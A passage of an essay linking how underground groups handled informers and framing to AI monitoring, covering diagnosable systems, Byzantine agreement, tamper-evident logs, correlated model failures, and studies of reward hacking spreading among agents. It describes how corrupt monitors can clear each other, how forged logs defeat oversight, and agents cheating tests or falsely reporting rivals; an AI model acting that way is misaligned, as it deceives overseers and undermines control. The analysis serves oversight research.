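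If an informer in a secret armed group does ten times as much harm as a wrongful expulsion, the group should expel anyone whose probability of guilt is above about 9%. In an open group, where an informer might do only a quarter as much harm as a wrongful expulsion, the threshold is 80%. These harm ratios are invented, but they can be applied to the earlier example of a thousand-member group, where planted evidence left an accused member with a 13% chance of being guilty. An armed group would expel everyone accused, most of them innocent, while an open group would expel nobody.

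It would also expel nobody on honest evidence, which made guilt 62% likely, so 16 informers would stay. KOR accepted roughly this trade-off. It held no purge, and informers kept reporting on it until the end.

Publishing its members' names only partly explains why KOR avoided a purge. KOR was also nonviolent, so it had no executioners or interrogators to turn on its own people, and members it accused could go home. A secret group that rejected violence might have avoided a purge too. Openness also didn't make KOR's members trusting. The majority voted to keep defending Moczulski because of their view of the committee's purpose, and a different majority could have voted the other way.

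A group that avoided a purge could still be destroyed. KOR had taken its open methods partly from Russian dissidents, and the Moscow Helsinki Group, which also announced its members' names in 1976, closed in 1982 because the Soviet authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of its members. Poland's rulers were more cautious. Their former interior minister, Stanisław Kowalczyk, later said they had feared that trials would lead to the loss of Western credits. Milder repression probably explains more of KOR's survival than openness does, although the published names made it easier for foreign journalists and governments to notice when someone was imprisoned.

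Mass support for KOR mattered later. Prosecutors noted in January 1980 that KOR had won over few workers, so workers could hardly have been protecting it until then. But when the government considered arresting KOR's leaders in March 1981, Solidarity's national commission opposed the arrests almost unanimously. The Confederation of Independent Poland, Moczulski's new party, also operated openly, but workers made no such declaration when the government arrested its leaders in autumn 1980.

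Churches gave the East German groups more protection than they gave KOR. Most East German groups met on church premises, and the raid on the Environmental Library embarrassed the state partly because it targeted a parish. Poland's Catholic hierarchy mostly disliked KOR, even though two priests were members, and one bishop considered its members more hostile to the Church than the ruling communists were.

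The collapse of the regimes accounts for much of what happened in 1989. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to save its allies, and East Germans were leaving in large numbers through Hungary. The collapse can't explain how KOR lasted from 1976 to 1981, or why it didn't turn on its own members. Openness and the refusal to punish people on suspicion are still a good explanation for both, provided the state is not prepared to imprison everybody on the list.

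### After the files opened

In January 1992, Germany began letting people read their Stasi files. Vera Wollenberger, a peace activist, found that her husband had informed on her. The files cleared other people of old suspicions, but by then those suspicions had already ended friendships.

In Poland, the disputes have been harder to settle. *The Reliability of "Files" and Collaboration with the Security Service (SB)* (Brzechczyn, 2014) describes two camps, one that considers the surviving secret police records incomplete and inaccurate and one that trusts them. Wałęsa's case contains evidence for both views. He denies having informed, and a court cleared him in 2000. But in 2016 a large set of documents turned up in the home of a former interior minister, and experts identified Wałęsa's handwriting in it. The secret police are known to have forged documents about him, so handwriting alone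 should not decide the matter. However, wholesale forgery is unlikely because so many of the documents date from the early 1970s, when he was an unknown electrician and nobody had a reason to frame him.

Colleagues could not always tell from a record of past informing whom they should still distrust. Marian Jurczyk led the Szczecin strikes in 1980 and became one of Solidarity's best-known leaders. According to Siedziako, the secret police had recruited him in 1977, but his cooperation had effectively ended in 1979. They approached him again during the strikes, and he refused.

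Moczulski's case remains in dispute. Polish courts found that he had falsely denied collaborating, but in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair. His defenders at eArchiwum KPN argue that a long-serving informer with his contacts would have reported on Kuroń and Lipski, and that neither his alleged informer file nor the files on those men contain such reports. The argument has some force, but the secret police destroyed many records in 1989 and 1990, so the missing reports are weaker evidence than they would be if the archive were complete.

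Former officers have added to the confusion. One unnamed colonel claimed that the most valuable agents signed nothing, and that officers filed these agents' reports under the name of an innocent person from the same circle. Spałek does not entirely dismiss the claim, but he notes that it served the colonel's interests by implying that anybody could have been an agent.

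## Small closed groups and the structure of secret networks

KOR printed its members' addresses under its statements, but the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI kept its members' names from the public for more than forty years. On the night of 8 March 1971, its members broke into the Bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took about a thousand documents, including the one that first made the word COINTELPRO public. Some 200 agents looked for the burglars but caught none of them.

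### The Media burglary

William Davidon, who taught physics at Haverford College near Philadelphia, believed the FBI was suppressing opposition to the Vietnam War and wanted proof. In late 1970 he privately asked nine people what they thought of burgling an FBI office, according to *The Burglary* by Medsger (2014), who had reported on the stolen files for *The Washington Post*. They took the idea seriously because they trusted Davidon's judgement. Two agreed at once, others thought about it for days, and only one, a philosophy professor, refused.

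Davidon picked people he knew, so an informer could not simply volunteer. Several of them had already broken the law for the peace movement. Three of the burglars tell their story in Democracy Now!'s *From COINTELPRO to Snowden, the FBI Burglars Speak Out After 43 Years* (2014), the second part of an interview. In the first part, Bonnie Raines said that she and her husband John had helped raid a draft board in North Philadelphia and destroy its files. A shared crime is a fairly good test of loyalty, because an informer might have had everyone arrested. But a patient handler will overlook a crime to protect a source, as the British Army did with Stakeknife.

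Davidon took some chances. The FBI was tapping his phone when he rang Keith Forsyth, a taxi driver, and invited him to a "party", their code for an action. He explained what he had in mind only when they met outdoors.

From January the group watched the streets around the office on most weekday evenings, then met in the Raineses' attic to plan. Forsyth practised picking locks on a dummy door. Each member knew all the others and the whole plan, so a single informer could have sent everyone to prison.

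A few days before the burglary, one of the nine dropped out, and the other eight went ahead without him. Two or three weeks after the burglary, he came to the Raineses' house and told John Raines he thought he would have to turn them in. His girlfriend had told him that the stolen files identified missile sites around Philadelphia. Raines said the files contained nothing of the kind and asked whether he had ever thought she might work for the FBI. The man left and kept the secret.

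Raines was guessing about the girlfriend, and his question came close to snitch-jacketing her, though he seems to have believed his guess. His denial about the missile sites was probably just as important, because it addressed the dropout's real worry. Raines also let him go. The group had committed itself to nonviolence, and threats might have driven the dropout to the police. Still, the visit could have ended badly. According to Medsger, the FBI put the dropout under 24-hour surveillance within a day of the burglary and watched him for weeks. If agents were still following him, he led them to the Raineses' home.

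### Why the burglars stopped

The burglars met for the last time just before they released copies of the files, and promised one another to take the secret to their graves. Bonnie Raines said their work was done. They had wanted evidence to reach the public and Congress and had no further plans as a group, so they could stop after one night's work, unlike a guerrilla army or a political party.

Stopping early made exposure much less likely. Suppose that in each month of activity, each of nine members has a 1% chance of giving the group away, through a careless call or an arrest. The chance that somebody does so within t months is

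1 − 0.99^(9t).

That comes to about 24% over three months of planning and 89% over two years. The 1% is invented. Stopping doesn't remove the risk that somebody will talk later, but it ends the meetings, phone calls and new crimes that give the police most of their chances.

The burglars were also careful. Bonnie Raines had visited the office beforehand, posing as a student interested in careers for women in the FBI, and kept her gloves on throughout. Forsyth learned locksmithing partly from a correspondence course and made his own tools, so he left no record of buying them. When John Raines learned that investigators could trace a photocopy to a particular machine, he warned Davidon, who scratched the drum of the copier he had used at Haverford.

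Luck probably mattered as much. The FBI quickly decided that the leader was John Peter Grady, a prominent Catholic activist who had organised draft board raids. It had a sketch of Bonnie Raines but never learned her name, and many women in the movement fitted the description. Davidon was an unindicted co-conspirator in the case of an alleged plot to kidnap Henry Kissinger. The Justice Department did not want to complicate that case, so it forbade the FBI to question him. Days after the burglary he read the burglars' statement aloud at a meeting of clergy, and nobody questioned him even after a local newspaper reported it on its front page.

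The FBI closed the investigation in 1976, when the time limit for prosecution had passed. Around 1988 John Raines let the secret slip to Medsger over supper, when he introduced her to his youngest daughter as the reporter they had sent the files to. Medsger eventually found seven of the eight burglars, and most of them let her name them in 2014.

### Ties that existed before the risk

Davidon's way of choosing people fits a finding by the sociologist Bonnie Erickson. In *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981), she argued that when exposure is dangerous, people recruit those they already trust, so a secret group takes its shape from relationships that existed before the risk. Her argument went against an older view that secret societies are generally hierarchical. In *Covert networks*, a review of the research, Oliver (2014) notes that Erickson's cases ranged from the underground in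 Auschwitz to marijuana users in Cheltenham. The network was centralised where a few people controlled recruitment, as in Auschwitz, but not where anyone could bring in a friend, as in Cheltenham.

Old friendships offer some protection against framing. In the earlier example of a thousand-member group, a sighting near a police station raised the probability that a randomly chosen member was guilty to 62%. The group might start with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 that a friend of twenty years is guilty, and the same sighting would raise it to just 0.8%. But old friendships also protect real traitors, as they did Azef.

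Relying on friends also failed some of the Media burglars within months. In August 1971 two of them, Forsyth and Robert Williamson, joined a raid on a draft board in Camden, New Jersey. Robert Hardy, a friend of one of the raiders, had told the FBI about the plan, and agents were waiting. The jury later acquitted the defendants, partly because the FBI had helped the raid through Hardy. The raiders had recruited through trusted friends, much as Davidon had, but there were 28 defendants, and a larger group has more friends who might inform.

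Prior ties also help the police decide where to look. The FBI was right to search for the Media burglars among Catholic peace activists, but it settled on the wrong person as their leader.

### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

Members of a secret group need to communicate, but each contact gives the police another way to uncover the group. In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2008) treat this trade-off as a solvable mathematical problem. They represent a group of n people as a network of points joined by ties and score the network on efficiency and secrecy.

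Efficiency depends on how many steps a message needs to get from one member to another. If T is the sum of the shortest distances from every member to every other, then

I = n(n − 1) / T.

A group in which everybody talks directly to everybody scores 1. Secrecy is the share of members who stay hidden, on average, after the police catch one at random. If each of the prisoner's ties gives away the person at the other end with probability p, and members have d ties on average, then

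S = 1 − (1 + p × d) / n.

The best structure has the highest I × S. Game theorists call this the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise two negotiators would reach if one cared only about efficiency and the other only about secrecy.

When p is below one half, the fully connected structure scores highest. Above one half, the best structure is a star, in which one central person deals with everyone else and the others never meet. In a group of six with p at 0.1, the fully connected structure scores 0.75, the star 0.48, and a ring, in which each member knows two neighbours, 0.44. With p at 0.9, the fully connected structure scores 0.08, the star 0.35, and the ring 0.30. The fully connected structure was a reasonable choice for the Media burglars, who met in an attic for a few months.

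These results assume that the police are equally likely to catch any member, but the person at the centre of a star is usually busier and easier to notice. When Lindelauf and colleagues let the risk depend on a member's position, networks of small cells did best. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that for groups of 25 and 40, the best structures consisted of cells around one central person.

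### Compartmentation and false accusations

The model treats ties between members as channels for messages and as a danger, but members also use them to check what they hear about one another. In the three groups of six, suppose that a prisoner names everyone he knows and that only people who know an accused member can check a rumour about him.

| Structure | Members one prisoner exposes | Members who can check a rumour | Can they compare notes without the accused? |
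|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 if he is the centre, otherwise 1 | 5 if it concerns the centre, otherwise 1 | No |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | Only through the other three members |
| Fully connected | 5 | 5 | Yes, directly |

The middle columns match because acquaintance is mutual. Everyone a member could betray could also vouch for him, so a group that removes ties to limit betrayals loses the same number of possible witnesses.

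Suppose each person who knows an innocent suspect has a 50% chance of remembering something that clears him, such as being with him when he was supposedly meeting the police. In the fully connected group, the chance that at least one of the five others can clear him is 97%. In the ring it is 75%. An ordinary member of the star knows only the person at the centre, so his chance is 50%.

A forger who wants to frame an ordinary member of a star network only has to deceive the person at the centre. If the traitor is at the centre, he can accuse anyone, and the others can't compare what he has told each of them. In a fully connected group, a false rumour reaches every member in one step, but that includes the people who can disprove it.

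Compartmentation does limit arrests. If each prisoner has an even chance of naming everyone he knows, and the police arrest everyone named, the first arrest leads on average to 2.5 more in the fully connected group, 1.8 in the ring and 1.7 in the star. If every prisoner talks, the police can reach every member of all three groups. But this takes three rounds of arrests in the ring and only one in the fully connected group, so some of the ring's members may have time to escape.

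Real groups do not follow these designs very closely. One common measure is density, the share of all possible ties that exist. Oliver found reported densities of 9% in a Turkish network and 23% to 36% in three conspiracies in the American electrical equipment industry, while another researcher called 43% high. These figures are difficult to compare because density falls as groups grow. A ring of six people has a density of 40%, while a ring of forty has a density of only 5%. Oliver also doubts that members can plan their network's structure, since few of them can see all of it.

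In *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, Crossley, Edwards and colleagues used a Home Office list of court appearances to test predictions about secrecy on British suffragettes between 1906 and 1914. According to Oliver's summary, more secretive networks were less dense and less centralised. The lower density fits the theory, but the lower centralisation counts against the simple star and might instead fit a network of cells.

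Members of active groups also argue over how much secrecy they want. Brough, Jensen and Albrecht (2025), in *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement*, interviewed climate activists and joined them at protests. They found tensions between openness and secrecy, and between making one's own security decisions and depending on other people's. One careless member can undo everyone else's precautions, but policing members' habits gives them another reason to suspect each other.

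### Fear of infiltration in the Republic of New Africa

The Republic of New Africa, which black nationalists founded in Detroit in 1968, could not close itself off as Davidon's group had. It wanted an independent black nation in five Southern states, so it needed public support and a steady supply of recruits. The political scientist Christian Davenport tells its story in *How Social Movements Die* (2015), using an unusually detailed archive on the group and on the local, state and federal authorities that watched it.

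In March 1969 a gunman killed a policeman outside a Detroit church where the organisation had been meeting. Police stormed the church and arrested more than 140 people. The authorities also had informants in the organisation, and members knew this was likely. By the end of the year, the two brothers who had led its founding were falling out, partly over whether to move the organisation south. The Detroit organisation declined over the next few years.

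Davenport argues that neither repression nor internal quarrels alone can explain such a decline, because each makes the other worse. Leaders try to prepare members for what they expect the state to do, and the state tries to disrupt those preparations. A group can prepare for a raid by finding lawyers and bail money, but preparing for informers means being warier of newcomers and saying less at meetings, which makes it harder to recruit people or settle disagreements. Members who trust one another can put up with a good deal of repression, but the fear of informers weakens that trust even when no informer is present.

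This gradually weakened the group without a purge like those in Algeria or the Philippines. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from fear, since the brothers disagreed about strategy and might have split anyway.

### The groups missing from the record

Groups that survived may simply have faced weaker attacks. Suppose the police seriously attack 50 of 100 secret groups and destroy 45 of them, while five of the other 50 collapse by themselves. Fifty groups survive, but 45 of them never faced a serious attack. Veterans of those 45 may sincerely credit their survival to careful recruitment or good discipline, though these precautions were never seriously tested. To find out whether the precautions worked, a historian would have to compare the five groups that survived an attack with the 45 that the police destroyed.

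The FBI's huge investigation of the Media burglars began after they had finished. The FBI never had the chance to forge letters between them or place an informer in the attic, so we can infer little from their success about how they would have coped with a false accusation.

Police records have a different bias. Researchers who map secret networks often rely on records of arrests and trials, so they learn most about people who got caught. The suffragette data, for example, consist entirely of court appearances, so a woman who broke windows for years without being arrested would not appear in them.

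A group that succeeds completely may leave no account, or a false one. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Medsger he had always assumed that disgruntled agents carried out the Media burglary, because outsiders could not have known which files to take. Other agents had told him the same. The burglars did not need to know, because they took every file in the office. If they had kept their promise of silence, historians would have been left with the FBI's 33,698-page record of its investigation, in which the bureau named the wrong man as leader.

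## What monitors that accuse one another can prove

Underground groups had to judge accusations without knowing how many traitors they had. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied an easier version of this problem, in which an investigator knows the maximum number of traitors and the members' verdicts on one another. Their work was about machines with broken parts, but the results also apply to AI monitors that judge each other.

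### Units that test each other

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966; journal version 1967) imagined a computer made up of units that test one another. Each test labels the other unit as working or faulty. A working unit always gives the right result, but a faulty one may give either result, so it can label a working unit as faulty or another faulty unit as working. An investigator outside the system collects the results and tries to identify every faulty unit, knowing only that there are at most t of them.

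They proved that when up to t units may be faulty, the investigator can be sure of succeeding only if there are at least 2t + 1 units and at least t others test each one. With 2t units, half might be faulty, and the faulty half can accuse the working half just as the working half accuses it. If a unit has fewer than t testers, they might all be faulty without reaching the limit of t, so nobody could tell whether the unit itself was faulty too.

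Meeting both conditions is not always enough to identify a faulty unit. Suppose at most one of four units is faulty, A and B test only each other, and C and D test only each other. If A and B accuse each other, one of them is faulty, but the results can't show which because no other unit has tested either. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proves that the two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other, and also gives a condition for the general case.

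Dahbura and Masson later gave a criterion that is easier to apply, which *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) restates. For any two different sets of possible culprits, each with at most t members, some unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. That tester is honest whichever set is guilty, so its result rules out one of the sets.

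### Four monitors and five

Suppose four monitors all test one another, and the operator knows that at most two are corrupt. A and B are honest, so they clear each other and accuse C and D. C and D are corrupt, and they clear each other and accuse A and B. The operator would see exactly the same accusations if A and B were the corrupt pair. Repeating the tests would not help, and there is no fifth monitor to break the tie.

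The operator learns that one of these two pairs is corrupt, and might have other information that favours one side. To avoid being identified, C and D also have to clear each other. If C accused D, the operator could identify them both as corrupt, because an honest C and D would have cleared each other.

With five monitors, at most two of them corrupt, the operator can identify the corrupt ones. Suppose A, B and C are honest and D and E are corrupt. A, B and C all clear each other and accuse D and E. If any one of the three is honest, so are the two it clears, which means that the three are either all honest or all corrupt. Three corrupt monitors would exceed the limit of two, so A, B and C must be honest, and the operator can believe their reports about D and E regardless of what D and E say.

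Having every monitor test every other takes 20 tests. Preparata and colleagues showed that ten are enough if they form a circle and each tests the next two. Even five tests, with each monitor testing only the next one, will always identify at least one culprit if there are any. The operator can replace that monitor and test again.

This reasoning depends on at most two of the five monitors being corrupt. If three were corrupt, they could clear each other and accuse the honest pair. The same reasoning would then convict both honest monitors, and no one could detect the mistake from the accusations alone.

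### What framing does to the proof

The argument also assumes that honest monitors judge correctly. An AI monitor judges from logs and messages, some of which may be forged. An enemy could plant evidence against C that convinces every other honest monitor. The table applies the five-monitor argument, still with a limit of two, to several cases.

| Corrupt monitors | What the enemy forges | Monitors the operator convicts |
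|---|---|---|
| D and E | Nothing | D and E |
| None | Evidence against C | C |
| D | Evidence against C | C and D |
| D and E | Evidence against C | No answer, because no set of two or fewer fits the accusations |
| D and E | Evidence against C, and clean records for D and E | C |

The guarantee fails even when every monitor is honest. Four of them accuse C, and C's reports, which clear the others, do not change the verdict. Similarly, the Communist leaders who expelled William Albertson over a forged report did not have to be disloyal to reach the wrong verdict.

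If D and E are corrupt and the enemy frames only C, A and B accuse three monitors, which is more than the limit allows. The operator can at least tell that some assumption has failed, but might well conclude that there are three traitors and remove C along with D and E.

An operator could allow for forgery by counting each fooled monitor as faulty. With f corrupt monitors and m fooled ones, the group would need at least 2(f + m) + 1 members. This might work if the forgery reaches only a few monitors. But if every honest monitor reads the same forged file, m grows with the group, so adding members can't make the group large enough.

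*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) mentions later work that lets correct units make mistakes when they test others. Repeating a test can help with random mistakes, but a monitor that rereads the same forged file will probably reach the same verdict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which AI agents do business with one another, allows for both kinds of error. Its honest agents follow the rules, but misleading inputs can still sway their decisions.

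### The Byzantine generals

An operator who collects every accusation can be sure that each monitor has given only one version of its accusations. Without a trusted operator, monitors must exchange accusations among themselves, and a corrupt monitor can accuse monitor A to some and clear it to others. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when the honest members of a group can still agree.

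"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With only a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can prevent this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is loyal and has to retreat for the same reason.

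Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received and then obeys the majority. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

That limit applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents the sender completely controls. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, they can cope with any number of traitors. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, because he would need the commander's signature. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can catch him by comparing copies.

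When two monitors are corrupt, signatures reduce the number of monitors needed from seven to five. The five monitors can exchange signed accusations until all the honest ones hold the same list, then apply the five-monitor argument to that list.

But the monitors could all agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues discuss a missile defence system whose computers take their data from a radar. If the radar is faulty, the paper's method guarantees only that every working computer uses the same value. Monitors that share a forged log could likewise all agree on the wrong culprit.

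### Logs that reveal tampering

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, tried to protect honest computers from false accusations by requiring proof that anyone could check. Each computer in their network, which they call a node, keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Each entry k also gets a hash, a short code that in practice changes if anything in the entry changes:

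h(k) = H(h(k−1), s(k), t(k), H(c(k))).

H is the hash function, and s, t and c are the entry's number, type and content. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash.

When a node sends a message, it signs the current hash of its log and attaches it. The receiver logs the message and sends back a signed hash of its own. Each side can then prove that the other recorded the exchange, and neither can invent a message from the other without a matching signature. If a node keeps two logs and shows them to different people, its signed hashes will not fit into a single chain.

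Other nodes act as witnesses. They fetch the node's log, feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the software and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the outputs differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault, and PeerReview classes the node as "exposed". A node that fails to answer is only "suspected", and can clear itself by answering.

Haeberlen and colleagues proved that PeerReview never exposes a correct node. Three liars can convict two honest monitors in the five-monitor argument, but even a hundred liars can't expose one honest node in PeerReview, because they have no log that shows it departing from its software. The researchers contrast this with reputation systems, in which a coalition of faulty nodes can denounce a correct one.

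Catching a faulty node takes at least one honest witness. If a tenth of 1,000 nodes are faulty and each node has six randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a thousand.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions that are harder to meet with AI agents:

- Nobody can forge an honest node's signature. The program that runs an agent usually holds its signing key, so an intruder who controls that program can sign in the agent's name.
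- The software always produces the same output from the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an honest agent's replay may not match its log. An operator could record the random choices as well, but would then need to reproduce the model's calculations very closely.
- The reference software defines correct behaviour. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network whose members may offer any amount of space. A member who offers none defeats the purpose of the network without breaking its rules. No reference program exists for "do not collude".

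### What a signature leaves open

A signed log can prove that an agent sent a message, but not who influenced the agent or why it acted. Suppose an agent reads a document that a stranger has altered and then proposes deleting a backup. The signature correctly identifies the agent as the sender. If the log also records what the agent read beforehand, an investigator can find the document, but still has to decide whether the agent was gullible, careless or looking for an excuse to delete the backup.

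PeerReview has a similar difficulty checking information from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log would show no fault, so somebody would need another station nearby or a satellite image to discover the error.

Some recent monitoring systems are designed on the assumption that their records are sound. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, keep agents' logs in a separate environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. They assume that attackers cannot alter the logged events or falsify their origin. An LLM then reads the record and decides whether a pending action is harmful.

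Even under this assumption, the LLM flagged some innocent agents. In a test on 149 recorded runs from a public benchmark, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs when it checked every action, but also flagged 8 of the 68 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7. When simple rules chose which actions it checked, it caught 72.8% and flagged 4 of the 68, a ratio of about 12. The records were accurate, so the false alarms came from how the LLM interpreted them.

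The paper's opening example also shows how a correct alarm can lead to a questionable sanction. A phishing email misleads a chain of agents. The monitor stops the harmful change, traces it to the email, and then isolates one of the misled agents. Isolating the agent is a sensible emergency measure, but it would be a poor basis for judging the agent disloyal.

### Language models as generals

The theorems establish that a suitable procedure exists. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether language models find one when asked to agree. They had 15 honest copies of a small Llama model try to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. With two malicious agents added, a number well below the theoretical limit, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on the settings. The honest agents sometimes failed to agree even with no malicious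 agents present.

A simple filter from the older theory fixed this. Before each honest agent chose its next number, the program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals. The honest agents then agreed with one another in every trial that included two malicious agents. The filter suited the test because the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the extremes.

Monitors could trim suspicion scores in the same way. If seven monitors score a suspect and at most two are corrupt, dropping the two highest and two lowest scores leaves only scores within the range of the honest ones. But if forged evidence has raised all the honest scores, the remaining scores will be high as well.

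*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that a single malicious agent was enough to make agreement collapse in a similar game. It also compared groups with no malicious agents that differed only in whether their instructions warned that there might be some. The groups without the warning reached agreement more reliably. Davenport found something similar in the Republic of New Africa, where fear of informers did harm whether or not one was present.

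*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that LLM agents working on school mathematics problems could keep their consensus when as many as six of the seven agents (85.7%) were malicious, far above the classical limit of just under a third. This is probably because an agent can solve such a problem itself and ignore its neighbours. A monitor, however, usually needs evidence from elsewhere to establish a colleague's guilt.

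*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as accidental, so a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f errors. Tolerating f traitors would take 3f + 1 agents. The smaller group saves money when nobody is attacking the system, but a majority of its agents must still be right, which is doubtful if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Copies that fail together

All these limits are on the number of faults, whatever their cause. The theorems hold even if all the traitors work together, provided their number stays within the limit. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that the classical theory does not assume independent failures, which is more accurate than the
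description in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which says that it does. Independence matters when an operator argues that the number of faults will stay within the limit.

Suppose each of five monitors wrongly condemns an innocent agent 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will wrongly condemn the agent about 0.12% of the time. If all five are copies of one model that always err together, a false majority occurs 5% of the time, about 43 times as often, and adding more copies would not reduce that rate. Even if only one percentage point of the 5% comes from a shared flaw, a false majority still occurs just over 1% of the time.

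Programs can fail together even when different people write them. Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write software to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents running 23 models and also found substantial shared failure. The same paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

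Voting among models has similar limits. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which asking several models what was true could be no better than asking once, or could even amplify misconceptions the models shared. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the general problem "monoculture collapse" and warns that agreement among agents can make a shared error look reliable.

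An operator can reduce the risk by using models from different companies and measuring how often they fail on the same cases. Forged evidence is harder to deal with, because it can mislead models that have nothing else in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* notes that neither diversity nor debate helps when every participant relies on the same faulty evidence. If five different models read the same log, they count as only one source on whether that log is genuine. Adding a second log, kept by a separate system that the forger could not reach, would help more than adding a sixth model.

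### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up faults from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

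When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling agents that passing code would be accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

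In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated themselves. A monitor that publishes its evidence may therefore teach other agents to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents kept silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

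A network of 256 agents can tolerate 85 traitors under the rule for unsigned messages. On the first problem, the number of cheats among the 191 agents that were not planted nearly tripled to about 57, which is still under that limit. An operator who set the limit by testing agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how many would cheat. Still, an agent that cheats on a programming test will not necessarily lie about other agents, and Vaid did not ask these agents to accuse anyone.

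Warnings worked best when they came before the automatic check had approved the cheating. In teams where one member had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a single warning if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

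Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all of which used programming problems with one faulty test. Similar behaviour has appeared in less controlled settings. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents looking for good techniques in a shared library found fraudulent proofs that the system had accepted automatically. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits through a message board. It adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

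Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two small open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A team that mixed it with the other models would therefore not have failed all at once on this task. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an operator can't assume that a model that resists cheating on one task will resist it on another.

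## An experiment in which AI agents report one another

Vaid's agents copied one another's cheating, but nobody asked them to accuse one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt made AI agents compete for rewards, gave them rules and let them report rule-breakers to the platform, which could permanently remove an agent. A removed agent earned nothing more, which often left more for the others, so agents could gain by reporting rivals that had done nothing wrong.

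### The three environments

In the first environment, agents wrote posts to advertise products. Each round, 64 simulated users could vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake that could hold 3,000 fish. Each agent could catch up to 100 a round, and the remaining fish bred. If the stock fell below 100, the fishery collapsed and no agent could earn any more. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

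The marketing and chatbot environments had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the lake had between 4 and 20. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every setting eight times with different random seeds. Half the agents were good and half were bad. The proofs about units that test each other require an honest majority, so the accusations alone could not have identified the bad agents with certainty.

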